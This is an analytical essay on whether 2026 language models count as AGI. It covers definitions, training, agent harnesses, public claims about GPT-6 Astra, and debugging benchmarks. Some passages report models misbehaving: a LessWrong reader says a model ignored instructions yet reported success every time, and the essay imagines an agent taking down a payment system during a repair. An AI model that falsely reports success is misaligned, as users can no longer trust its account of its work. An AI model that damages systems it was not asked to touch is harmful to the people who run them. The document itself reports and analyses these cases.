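# Are Current Language Models AGI? The Case from Debugging Skill and the Case from Missing Learning and Deduction

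## What does "AGI" mean, and what happens to a language model before and after release?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine whose mental abilities are as broad as a person's, in contrast to software that does one job, such as playing chess. But Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, found no agreed definition, and many of the existing definitions come from the companies that sell the systems. Language models have made the disagreement more pressing. These are neural networks that learn to predict text and are then trained further to follow instructions and do tasks. When OpenAI released its model Astra in September 2026, the company said that AGI might have arrived or be imminent, according to Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

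Much of the disagreement is about fairly ordinary work, such as the repair in this invented example. An online shop runs a small web service that records orders in a database. One night an administrator changes the database password, as the shop's security rules require every three months. The service still uses the old password, so the database rejects its requests and customers see error pages. The engineer on duty hands the problem to a language model that has access to the servers. Within ten minutes, the model reads the logs, finds the mismatch, gives the service the new password and checks that orders go through again.

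One colleague reads the record the next morning and concludes that the model has general intelligence, because it worked out what was wrong with systems it had never seen. Another says that the model will have forgotten the problem by tomorrow and will have to start from scratch when the password changes again in three months. This colleague also points out that developers train these models on thousands of outages, so the model may have recognized a familiar pattern rather than reasoned its way to the answer. The two could agree on everything the model did and still disagree about whether it shows general intelligence.

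### Training and release

A language model is, in effect, a very large formula. Text goes in, the formula combines it with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and out comes a probability for each word (strictly, each fragment of a word) that might come next. The weights start out random. In the first stage, pretraining, a program works through an enormous body of text and compares the model's prediction at each point with the word that actually follows. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual word: a p of 0.5 costs about 0.7, a p of 0.01 about 4.6. The program then calculates how the penalty would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

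new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the penalty for that weight

Everything a model retains from pretraining comes from repeating that step very many times, and it learns much more than grammar. For example, knowing what a database is and what tends to happen when a password changes helps it predict the next line of an engineer's account of an outage. In Musser's article, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, makes the point that predicting the next word is a single task but requires considerable knowledge of the world.

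In the second stage, post-training, developers keep adjusting the weights using different material. They first use example conversations to train the model to answer a question instead of continuing with more questions. Next, the model attempts a practice task, such as a repair, many times. A program checks which attempts worked, and the weights shift to make similar attempts more probable. When the practice resembles the work the model will later do, this is task-specific training, and its share is growing. According to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that gains increasingly come from refinements after the initial training, including refinements for specific tasks. Willison (2026) quotes Meta's announcement of Muse Spark 1.2, a model for which the company "significantly scaled up training compute on coding tasks" and widened the range of practice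 environments. The second colleague's suspicion therefore has some basis, but it is harder to say how far it discounts the repair.

Once the model is released, the company normally stops adjusting its weights. Every customer uses the same weights, and answering a question doesn't change them. The company may well train a successor, perhaps on records of how people used this version, but that doesn't change the model already in use.

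The context window is the limited amount of text that the model can take into account at once, and its contents differ from one conversation to the next. It holds the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever has happened so far in the session. Adding useful material to it can greatly improve the model's work. If the engineer pastes in the shop's own repair manual, for example, the model can follow procedures that appeared nowhere in its training. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it lasts as long as the text stays in the window. The second colleague wants continual learning, which is lasting improvement from experience after release, without loss of earlier abilities.

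### From model to agent

A model by itself only produces text. To repair anything it needs a harness, the software around it that supplies tools, notes and memory. Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, separates the agent, a decision-making loop driven by the model, from the harness that provides its context and carries out its commands. In the shop the loop might run like this:

1. The harness sends the model a block of text with its instructions, a list of tools and the alert about failing orders.
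2. The model writes a request, in a fixed format, to read the latest entries in the service's log.
3. The harness runs that command and adds the output to the text. One line records that the database rejected the password.
4. The harness sends the longer text back. The model writes another request, to find out when the password last changed. The answer is 2 a.m., a minute before the first error.
5. The model writes commands that give the service the new password, restart it and place a test order. The order succeeds.

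Schafer's *Harness Engineering* describes the same cycle, in which the model's output selects the tool, and the harness runs it and returns the result on the next turn. By step 5 the model is acting on something it found in step 3, but its weights have not changed, and the finding exists only as text in the context window.

The harness therefore determines what remains the next morning. A bare harness discards the text when the session ends. Another might save a note, "after a password change, restart the order service", and place it in the window when the next outage begins. Cloudflare's developer documentation lists memory among the things a harness usually puts into the prompt. With that note, the model might need two minutes instead of ten. People who agree on these facts can still disagree about whether the model has learned anything.

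The harness can greatly affect a model's score. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, the best score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was 62.7% with a harness that carried forward only the model's own notes and 99.9% with one that also preserved its reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A claim about "the model" may therefore be true of the system that customers use even if it is false of the weights alone. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, favour testing the whole system, partly because its components are becoming hard to separate. They concede that this awkwardly makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

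### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future weapons. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it. The paper soon fell into obscurity (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*). A few years later, the researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI" and asked friends for a less controversial name. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, dates this to "2002 or so", whereas Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date it to 2001. Neither Goertzel nor Legg knew of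 Gubrud's paper at the time.

Learning was part of the idea early on. The book described AGI systems as having the ability "to learn to solve new problems that they didn't know about" when they were built. This gives some historical support to the objection that current models do not learn, but early usage does not settle what the term means now, and several later definitions emphasize other things.

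### Four definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Under this definition, fixing the shop's outage is one paid task among many. To apply the definition, we need to know whether the model does this job better than people do, how much supervision it needs, and whether the same is true of most other jobs. How the model acquired its skill is irrelevant. Forgetting matters only through its effect on the work, but that effect could be large, because even a brilliant engineer would be a poor employee if they arrived every morning with no memory of the shop's systems.

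ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The idea goes back to François Chollet. Fletcher and Khan summarise his argument that developers can "buy" performance on a task with enough data or narrow optimisation, so performance alone reveals little about the capacity to generalise. On this view, the repair is almost no evidence of that capacity unless one knows how much practice came before it. A better test would give the model a system unlike any in its training and compare the number of steps it needs with the number needed by an engineer who is equally new to the system. ARC-AGI-3 does something similar with games, comparing the number of actions a model uses on each level with the median among people who completed that level. ARC Prize's wording leaves open whether a skill that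 is lost at the end of a session counts as acquired.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, take a person as the yardstick: an AGI can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They borrow their account of human abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of mental skills that psychologists built up from a century of test results. It yields ten areas worth 10% each, and 100% signifies AGI:

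- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- long-term memory storage
- long-term memory retrieval
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

On-the-spot reasoning includes deduction, and long-term memory storage means the ability to keep learning new information. In the shop example, an evaluator would examine how the model reasoned during the outage and check later what it had retained. A system that stored nothing could score at most 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave economic value out of their definition, so a model could in principle do most paid work without being AGI in their sense, or be AGI without being able to do most paid work.

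Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) replaces a single threshold for AGI with a scale that rates performance and generality separately. Performance runs from "Emerging", equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, through "Competent", at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, and "Expert", at least the 90th, up to "Superhuman". Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level. The shop's repair might rate "Expert" as a narrow skill, if nine out of ten qualified engineers would have done no better, without changing the model's general rating. "Competent AGI" requires the "Competent" level on most cognitive tasks, and Morris and colleagues think it best fits many older ideas of AGI. In September 2023 they placed the leading language models one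 level lower, at "Emerging AGI".

Agüera y Arcas would call even those models AGI, arguing that generality and level of performance are independent. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Morris and colleagues reply that performance must be measured alongside breadth, because a system that can attempt mathematics but often gets it wrong is not yet general in a useful sense. This seems right if the term is to guide decisions about which tasks to give to a machine. But someone then has to choose the tasks and the pass mark, and Fletcher and Khan point out that the levels leave the choice of tasks unresolved.

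Of these four definitions, OpenAI's is about results, ARC Prize's is about acquiring skill, and the other two treat learning as one of the things a system must be able to do. Morris and colleagues say that a definition should cover capabilities rather than processes, so a model need not think as a human does, but they also make the ability to learn new tasks a prerequisite for generality. On a natural reading of their definition, a saved note that reliably improved the next repair would count in the model's favour, even though the weights stayed fixed. Burnell and colleagues are more demanding. They observe that many current systems learn only during training or in context, and add that robust behaviour requires new knowledge and skills that last.

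### The two arguments

With these terms in place, the first colleague's reasoning comes out as follows.

- A1. Current models diagnose and repair faults in code and cloud systems about as well as skilled people do.
- A2. Doing so takes a general ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, which practice on similar faults could not replace.
- A3. A system with that general ability is AGI.
- Conclusion: current models are AGI.

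*AGI Happened on January 16, 2026* argues this way. In it, a developer describes how a model took less than an hour to solve a problem that the developer, a specialist in the area, could not easily solve. The developer calls this "intelligence by any metric that matters". The developer then spent several more hours debugging and tidying the result.

The second colleague's case has more parts.

- B1. A released model learns nothing lasting from its work.
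- B2. A general intelligence must keep what it learns.
- B3. Current models cannot truly deduce, that is, draw conclusions that must be true if the premises are true.
- B4. A general intelligence must be able to deduce.
- B5. Current models do well at debugging only because their developers trained them heavily on debugging.
- Conclusion: current models are not AGI.

For example, if every service in the shop that restarted after 2 a.m. has the new password, and the order service does not have it, we can deduce that the order service has not restarted since 2 a.m.

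If true, B1 and B2 are together enough to establish the conclusion, and so are B3 and B4, so an opponent has to refute at least one premise in each pair. B5 cannot establish the conclusion, because a model that owes its debugging skill to practice might still be general on other grounds. B5 is instead an objection to A2, since a repair that practice explains is no longer evidence of a general ability.

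Experiments can provide evidence about A1, A2, B1, B3 and B5, but A3, B2 and B4 depend on what one means by AGI. B2 and B4 follow almost directly from the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, which lists both abilities. Under OpenAI's definition, both claims need further evidence that most paid work requires those abilities. A3 is weaker than it looks, because all four definitions require breadth, and even an excellent record of fixing bugs covers only a small part of it. A3 is easier to support under a looser standard, such as that of the post *AGI is Here*, which counts a system as AGI if it can think, plan and achieve goals. Under the four stricter definitions, A3 needs the further premise that skill at debugging carries over to most other mental work.

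## Who has said that AGI is here, who disagrees, and what depends on the word?

People were announcing AGI well before language models could repair a server. In March 2023 *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, described OpenAI's GPT-4 as an early and still incomplete version of AGI. Later that year Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, of Stanford University, claimed without that qualification that AGI had arrived. Their reason, as Musser reports it, was that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

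The novelist and programmer Robin Sloan (2026), in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, puts the date earlier still. Sloan emphasizes the word "general". Earlier landmark systems each did one thing, such as playing Go. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers showed that a single model, GPT-3, could do a wide range of language tasks and, in Sloan's account, beat models trained specifically for them. Sloan imagines showing those researchers the models of 2026 and is sure they would call them AGI. That may well be right, but it is a guess about what people in 2020 would have said, and it adds nothing to what we know about the models. Sloan acknowledges that the models have gaps, and distinguishes their "immediate" generality from the "eventual" generality of a diligent human. So Sloan could accept everything the second colleague says about forgetting and still call the model AGI.

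That same month, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra disputed the policy writer Dean Ball's claim that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI or at least met OpenAI's definition. She wrote that the model still could not do some useful mental work, such as running a vending machine at a profit. She blamed this partly on weak learning on the job and inflexible long-term memory, which hold agents back on long, open-ended projects even where they beat experts at one-off tasks. On this argument, forgetting counts against AGI because it prevents useful work, whatever one thinks intelligence requires.

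### The exchange on LessWrong

The post *AGI is Here* appeared in February 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, about two weeks after the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3. Its author, who writes code with such models every day, listed four criteria for AGI that might have seemed reasonable in 2018. The author thought the models plainly met the first three: reasoning about new problems, making plans nobody had made before, and achieving goals, including ones the system sets for itself. The fourth was enough flexibility to "meaningfully attempt most tasks a human can". The author had some doubt about this one, since a chatbot cannot make a peanut butter sandwich, but attributed the problem to the harness and expected robotics to close the gap soon. The author conceded that people usually expect more of AGI, including continual learning, and so called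 the current models "minimum viable AGI".

The word "attempt" makes the fourth criterion easy to meet. A model that takes down the payment system while trying to fix the shop's order service has still attempted the repair.

The author cited daily experience as evidence, saying the models could now take on more work than one would expect of a junior engineer. When a reader complained that the post gave no examples, the author answered that readers were using the same models and could see for themselves, and that most seemed to agree. Another reader attributed that apparent agreement to selection bias, because people who disagree with such a post often move on without commenting. The author then described the post as a personal judgement written out of alarm, not a rigorous argument. The post is useful testimony from a skilled user about programming, but a poor guide to other work.

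Several readers pressed that point. One said that the models' competence drops steeply outside coding. Another had seen an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, plan and monitor its own work impressively in code but struggle with anything slightly different, and would have bet against Opus 4.6 outside code and mathematics. A third had asked a model to extract sections from books and reformat them, and complained that it ignored numbered instructions and reported success every time. The author suspected that the prompts were at fault or that the task was too unlike software engineering and the other work in the model's training, and mentioned giving models several hundred lines of instructions.

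That explanation also weakens the author's case, because a model's success may then be partly due to the task being close to its training, which is the second colleague's point about practice. The anecdote is weak evidence, though. Another reader had found that models extract text from books pretty well, and wondered whether the person complaining had chosen a weaker model.

One reader thought that summaries and document retrieval, in which software looks up relevant text and puts it into the context window, could only partly make up for models' limited memory. Models at the time could complete tasks that take a person about 12 hours, and this reader suspected that they failed at longer ones largely because they ran out of context. The reader thought a proper fix would need a new design rather than a bigger model, so it might take six months or six years. Someone else thought that agents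 already show a weak form of continual learning, worse than a person's, when they update their own notes and skill files.

One reader called AGI "latent", meaning that no existing model is AGI, but engineers could build it by putting a good enough harness around current models, without fundamentally new technology. Some people go further and say the raw intelligence is already there. Benjamin Todd replies in *Do we already have AGI?* that some of the gaps look like gaps in raw skill, and that if nobody has built the right harness yet, we don't yet have AGI. This seems right, because calling AGI latent is a forecast about what engineers will manage, and it could be a good forecast even if AGI isn't here yet.

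One reader also questioned whether there is a line to cross at all, borrowing a comparison with hikers who climb into a cloud and cannot say at which step they entered it, but should rope themselves together anyway. Another objected that "AGI" has meaning only in contrast to narrow AI, so a system is narrow if it cannot do even one computer task that a typical person can. That standard is clear but extremely strict. People have odd blind spots too, and Sloan argues, as Chollet did earlier, that a system can be general without being able to do everything.

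### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

Others who announced AGI in 2026 used their own definitions. In March Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said on a podcast that AGI was already here. He defined it as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion, according to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. Kahn noted that recent research papers contradicted Huang. In July Daniel Miessler (2026), in *I Think AGI Just Happened*, credited Claude Tag, an Anthropic product, and defined AGI as a system that can replace an average knowledge worker. Miessler reasons that even a basic office job contains dozens or hundreds of unpredictable small tasks, so doing the whole job takes a good deal of generality. This reasoning is better than the headline suggests, but it is hard to show that a product can do the whole job.

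In April, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, still placed AGI in the future, saying of text models that "it is going to go to AGI" (Big Technology, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). On 3 September, at a press briefing for the launch of GPT-6 Astra, he said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when asked whether this was a formal declaration, a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term".

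Brockman was no more definite about the date in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. He was clearer about learning. Asked whether writing things down was enough or whether AGI would need a model that learns continuously, he called it a detail whether memory sits in the weights or in a scratchpad. He cares whether the whole system can learn from its users and adapt to their needs, and he found it remarkable how much could be done with simple notes. If he is right, the second colleague's first premise is true of the weights but irrelevant. The question is then how well a system with notes adapts over weeks or months, which researchers can measure.

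Three days after the launch, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and credited Astra. This time he gave no definition and did not mention the $1 billion company.

Astra got its most striking score on ARC Prize's puzzle games, but ARC Prize declined to call the model AGI. When it released the games, it had said that even a perfect score would not prove that a model was AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not think they represent the complexity of the real world. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports also compared Astra's score in OpenAI's harness with its predecessor's score in a plainer one, which made an enormous jump look even larger.

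Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called the model impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He was pleased that it wrote compact symbolic descriptions of the games for itself, something he had urged on the field for nearly a decade. But he wanted to know how robust that ability was, and he expected the model to struggle with open-ended real-world tasks. He was harsher about Huang, who he said had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*).

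Forrester, a consultancy, then also declared that AGI had arrived. Its August 2025 definition had three parts: learning new skills, collaborating, and building tools. Forrester judged that Astra only just met the learning requirement, because what the model picks up "dies with the run". The second colleague could agree with that observation and conclude from it that AGI has not arrived.

A week after the launch, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game. It found no generally accepted test, and neither Huang nor Brockman had named one. Astra's published scores covered a wide range of work and were uneven, from 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems to 41.4% on a benchmark called AutomationBench. For some of the older tests, the only available evidence came from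 earlier GPT models, and nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some other proposed dimensions of intelligence. The paper also warned against crediting one system with another's work. A stronger internal model produced OpenAI's proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and Astra formalised and checked it.

The comparison includes ten tasks that Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, bet on at the end of 2024. They proposed that a system that could do at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Roytburg reports that the tasks include writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a film, and mastering a new video game within hours. On the day of Astra's launch, Marcus knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of them. Another of the ten is to turn written mathematical proofs into a form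 that software can check. Astra did this for the Navier–Stokes proof within days, but the task is to do it for proofs in general.

Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. The objection is fair, because hardly any well-educated adults could write an Oscar-worthy screenplay. Passing would be very strong evidence that a system is general, but a system could fail and still match an ordinary person.

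Academic critics made two different objections in Information Age. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, predicted that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Anyone with access to the model can test this prediction. Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, did not believe that Astra had achieved AGI, because in her view no definition or measure is stable enough to support the judgement. Her objection applies equally to Huang's announcement and to any confident claim that AGI has not arrived.

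In October, OpenAI released a large set of new mathematical results from an internal model. Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, wrote that the system could be a legitimate step toward AGI, or a clever use of proof-checking software and artificial training data "with no generality whatsoever". He could not tell which, because OpenAI had disclosed too little about its methods.

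### What the label decides

For several years, the word "AGI" had legal force in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest backer. The contract licensed OpenAI's technology to Microsoft but excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached it. Declaring AGI could therefore have cut off Microsoft's access to the most valuable models, so both companies had a financial stake in the decision. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. A later revision removed the contractual consequences of declaring AGI, as Brockman pointed out at the Astra briefing. Siegler concludes that OpenAI can now use "AGI" for marketing without giving anything up. The revision also means that OpenAI no longer needs an outside panel to agree before it uses the word.

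The word still affects how companies present themselves to investors. The Motley Fool's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* (2026) counts 29 companies that have used the language of AGI in filings to the US securities regulator since 2023. In his post, Huang was replying to the head of Crusoe, the builder of OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and expected to supply another 400,000 chips. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution and predicting voluntary slowdowns.

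On the first day of trading after Huang's post, shares in CoreWeave, a computing company that depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%, while Nvidia's fell 2%. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that share prices reflect too many things to be informative, and that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates are a better guide. By Halperin's rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected growth should add about a point to real rates. They have risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Astra added little. This is decent evidence that investors do not expect explosive growth soon. It has less bearing on whether a model matches a well-educated adult, since such a model might be adopted slowly or earn little.

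Sceptics and holdouts have interests too. Marcus has a public bet and a long record of criticism to defend. ARC Prize exists to measure the gap between AI and AGI, so its purpose depends on there being one. On the other side, Forrester, which says that AGI is here, sells the report containing its definition. Sloan suspects that AI companies gain by *not* declaring AGI, because they can keep justifying more money and electricity while the goal recedes. These motives help explain people's choice of words, but Astra's ability to do a given job doesn't depend on Huang's investments.

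Some people use the term "AGI" as a warning. *AGI is Here* was meant to alert readers to the danger, and its author favoured a coordinated pause in development. One reader feared that people would try the models, feel underwhelmed and ignore later warnings. This reader preferred to describe what AI could do three years ago, last year and last month, which is alarming whether or not anyone agrees about AGI. Another said that the constant alarm had led people to leave the forum to protect their mental health.

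In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes replacing AGI as a milestone with a "self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems that, with their robots, power stations and chip factories, could keep making copies of themselves if every human died. She thinks such a population could exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. She expects many people who say we already have AGI to find this forecast crazy. She likes this about the milestone because it exposes a disagreement about the future that the shared word "AGI" hides.

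### Why programmers and other users disagree

Programmers have made many of the boldest claims, and investors have followed. *2026*, an essay by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, declares AGI "here, now" and gives coding agents as the first example. People who use the models for other work often sound less impressed. Halperin asked GPT-5.6, the model before Astra, to move some old playlists from iTunes to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark.

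Part of the difference probably lies in the models. Marcus expects them to do best where a program can verify the answer, as it often can with code. The shop's test order, for example, either goes through or fails. But programmers also tend to have better harnesses, and they know what a good instruction looks like and can recognize and reject a bad repair. The LessWrong reader with the book extracts suggested that the post's author had really observed a model steered by a patient expert. If so, the expert's report would be accurate about what the two did together but would overstate what the model can do alone. On the other hand, someone who types one vague request into a chat window and gives up may be underrating the same model.

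Heavy users also have a blind spot, as Sloan noticed while working at Twitter. Its staff used the service more than anyone, yet the company repeatedly failed to make it understandable to newcomers. Sloan suspects that people who work at AI companies likewise know their products deeply but narrowly.

Surveys are of limited help because their questions tend to be about related issues rather than whether AGI is already here. In a survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, about three quarters of the AI researchers who answered thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey came well before Opus 4.6 and Astra, and the question was about a method rather than a system with tools and notes. Halperin helped run a survey of groups ranging from the general public to AI researchers, and Roytburg reports that most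 respondents expected AI to add about half a percentage point to economic growth. Someone could expect that much growth and believe either that AGI is already here or that it never will be.

A programmer who has watched a model fix forty bugs has seen it do one kind of work forty times. This is direct evidence for the first colleague's opening premise, that models fix bugs about as well as skilled people do, as long as someone also counts the failures and the hours spent cleaning up.

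## How good are current models at debugging code and repairing cloud systems?

To test premise A1, we need to know what a repair like the shop's demands.

### The shop's repair, step by step

A careful agent might take seven steps. Each draws on some mix of recall of general facts about computers, inference from what the agent has found, experiment, and knowledge of this particular company.

| Step | In the shop | What it needs |
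|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the alert | Orders have been failing since 2:01 a.m. | Recall of what the error code means |
| 2. List possible causes | A faulty release, a stopped database, a broken network link, a rejected login | Recall of how such services usually fail |
| 3. Query the logs | The database answered and refused the password | Experiment, in the mild sense of looking where different causes would leave different traces |
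| 4. Rule causes out | A refusal is an answer, so the database is running and the network reaches it | Inference |
| 5. Find the change | An administrator changed the password at 2 a.m., and the new one works when the agent tries it by hand | Company knowledge of where the shop records such changes, then an experiment |
| 6. Repair the service | The agent gives the service the new password and restarts it | Recall of the commands, and company knowledge of where the shop keeps passwords and when it allows a restart |
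| 7. Confirm | A test order succeeds and the errors stop | Experiment |

Training prepares the model well for the recall, because engineers have published many accounts of outages and a rejected login is a familiar cause. The inference in step 4 is short but useful because it rules out two causes without separate checks. A faulty release could still have overwritten the password setting, so the agent should also check when the shop last released new code.

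General training cannot teach an agent how a particular company's systems work, such as which other programs log in with the same account or whether a restart would interrupt a sale. An engineer who has worked there for years knows these things, but the agent must look them up or guess, and a bad guess can turn a small outage into a large one.

Real agents investigate much more than the table suggests. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 simulated cloud failures. In one, which is similar to the shop's failure, a service lacks a setting it needs to send requests. The agents typically ran about 19 to 28 read-only commands before trying to change anything.

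### How tests score a repair to code

SWE-bench, released in 2023, measures how well models fix problems in real software. Each task starts from a report that the maintainers of one of 12 open-source Python projects have already resolved. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. A program then applies the change and runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass if the bug is gone. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass if the change has not broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes. For the shop, the first set might change the database password while the service is running and check that the next order succeeds, and the second might check that refunds still work.

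In 2024, OpenAI and a group of software engineers selected 500 of these problems for SWE-bench Verified, after three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. Developers regularly reported scores on it when they launched models, and the best score reached 80.9%. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

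The company's reviewers had re-examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, about 82 problems, or a sixth of the benchmark. Many tests required details that the bug report did not mention. In one case, the tests called a new function by the exact name "get_annotation", so a good fix that used another name failed. In another, the tests checked for fixes to three bugs, though the report described only one.

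Contamination means that a model saw the problems or their solutions during training, which is hard to prevent when the problems come from public projects. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem, trying different approaches over 15 turns. For at least some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem. Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled an option from a later version of the software. The hidden tests required that option, but the bug report did not mention it.

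The models may still have been able to work out the answers, as a programmer who half remembers a solution might. The total score doesn't separate recall from reasoning.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, with longer and more realistic tasks. Within eight months, the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. If that estimate is right, sound tasks can account for at most 70 points of the top score, so the best model must have passed at least a third or so of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks have tests that check so little that an incomplete fix passes.

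Even sound tests only check whether the code works. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench's tests, for poor quality or for ignoring the project's conventions. A pass rate therefore overstates how much usable code a team would get. Maintainers also reject plenty of human work, so the figure doesn't show that models write worse code than people.

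### Scores on newer benchmarks

Newer benchmarks leave more room for improvement. Terminal-Bench gives an agent a command line and a job to finish there, which is close to what the shop's engineer does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the September launch, gives these percentages:

| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9 | 37.3 | 55.8 | 52.6 |
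| DeepSWE 1.1 | 74.1 | 72.7 | 67.4 | 73.7 |
| FrontierCode 1.1, main set | 53.3 | 47.5 | 50.9 | 53.4 |
| OpenAI's internal database migration tasks | 63.9 | 42.7 | 57.8 | – |

A vendor reported these figures and also wrote the test in the last row. On FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction to write clean code that a maintainer would accept.

Artificial Analysis, an outside firm, has run two of the benchmarks itself. In its *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Astra scores 59% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, or 56% inside Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness. That agrees well with the launch figure. On DeepSWE, however, Astra in Codex scores 68%, below the 72% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas OpenAI's table put Astra slightly ahead. Astra's improvement on Terminal-Bench looks real, but the gaps on DeepSWE are too small to rank the models.

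With a score of 58%, Astra still failed about two tasks in five. Neither OpenAI nor Artificial Analysis gives a comparable score for people, so we can't tell from these figures whether a skilled engineer would do better.

### How long a job can an agent finish?

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a measure with a human comparison built in. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled people to do self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Its staff then run an agent six times on each task and fit a curve for the chance of success, which can be written as

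p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are for people. The agent itself usually finishes several times faster than a person, when it finishes at all.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November 2026 with a task set that includes much longer jobs. Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The length of the tasks models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

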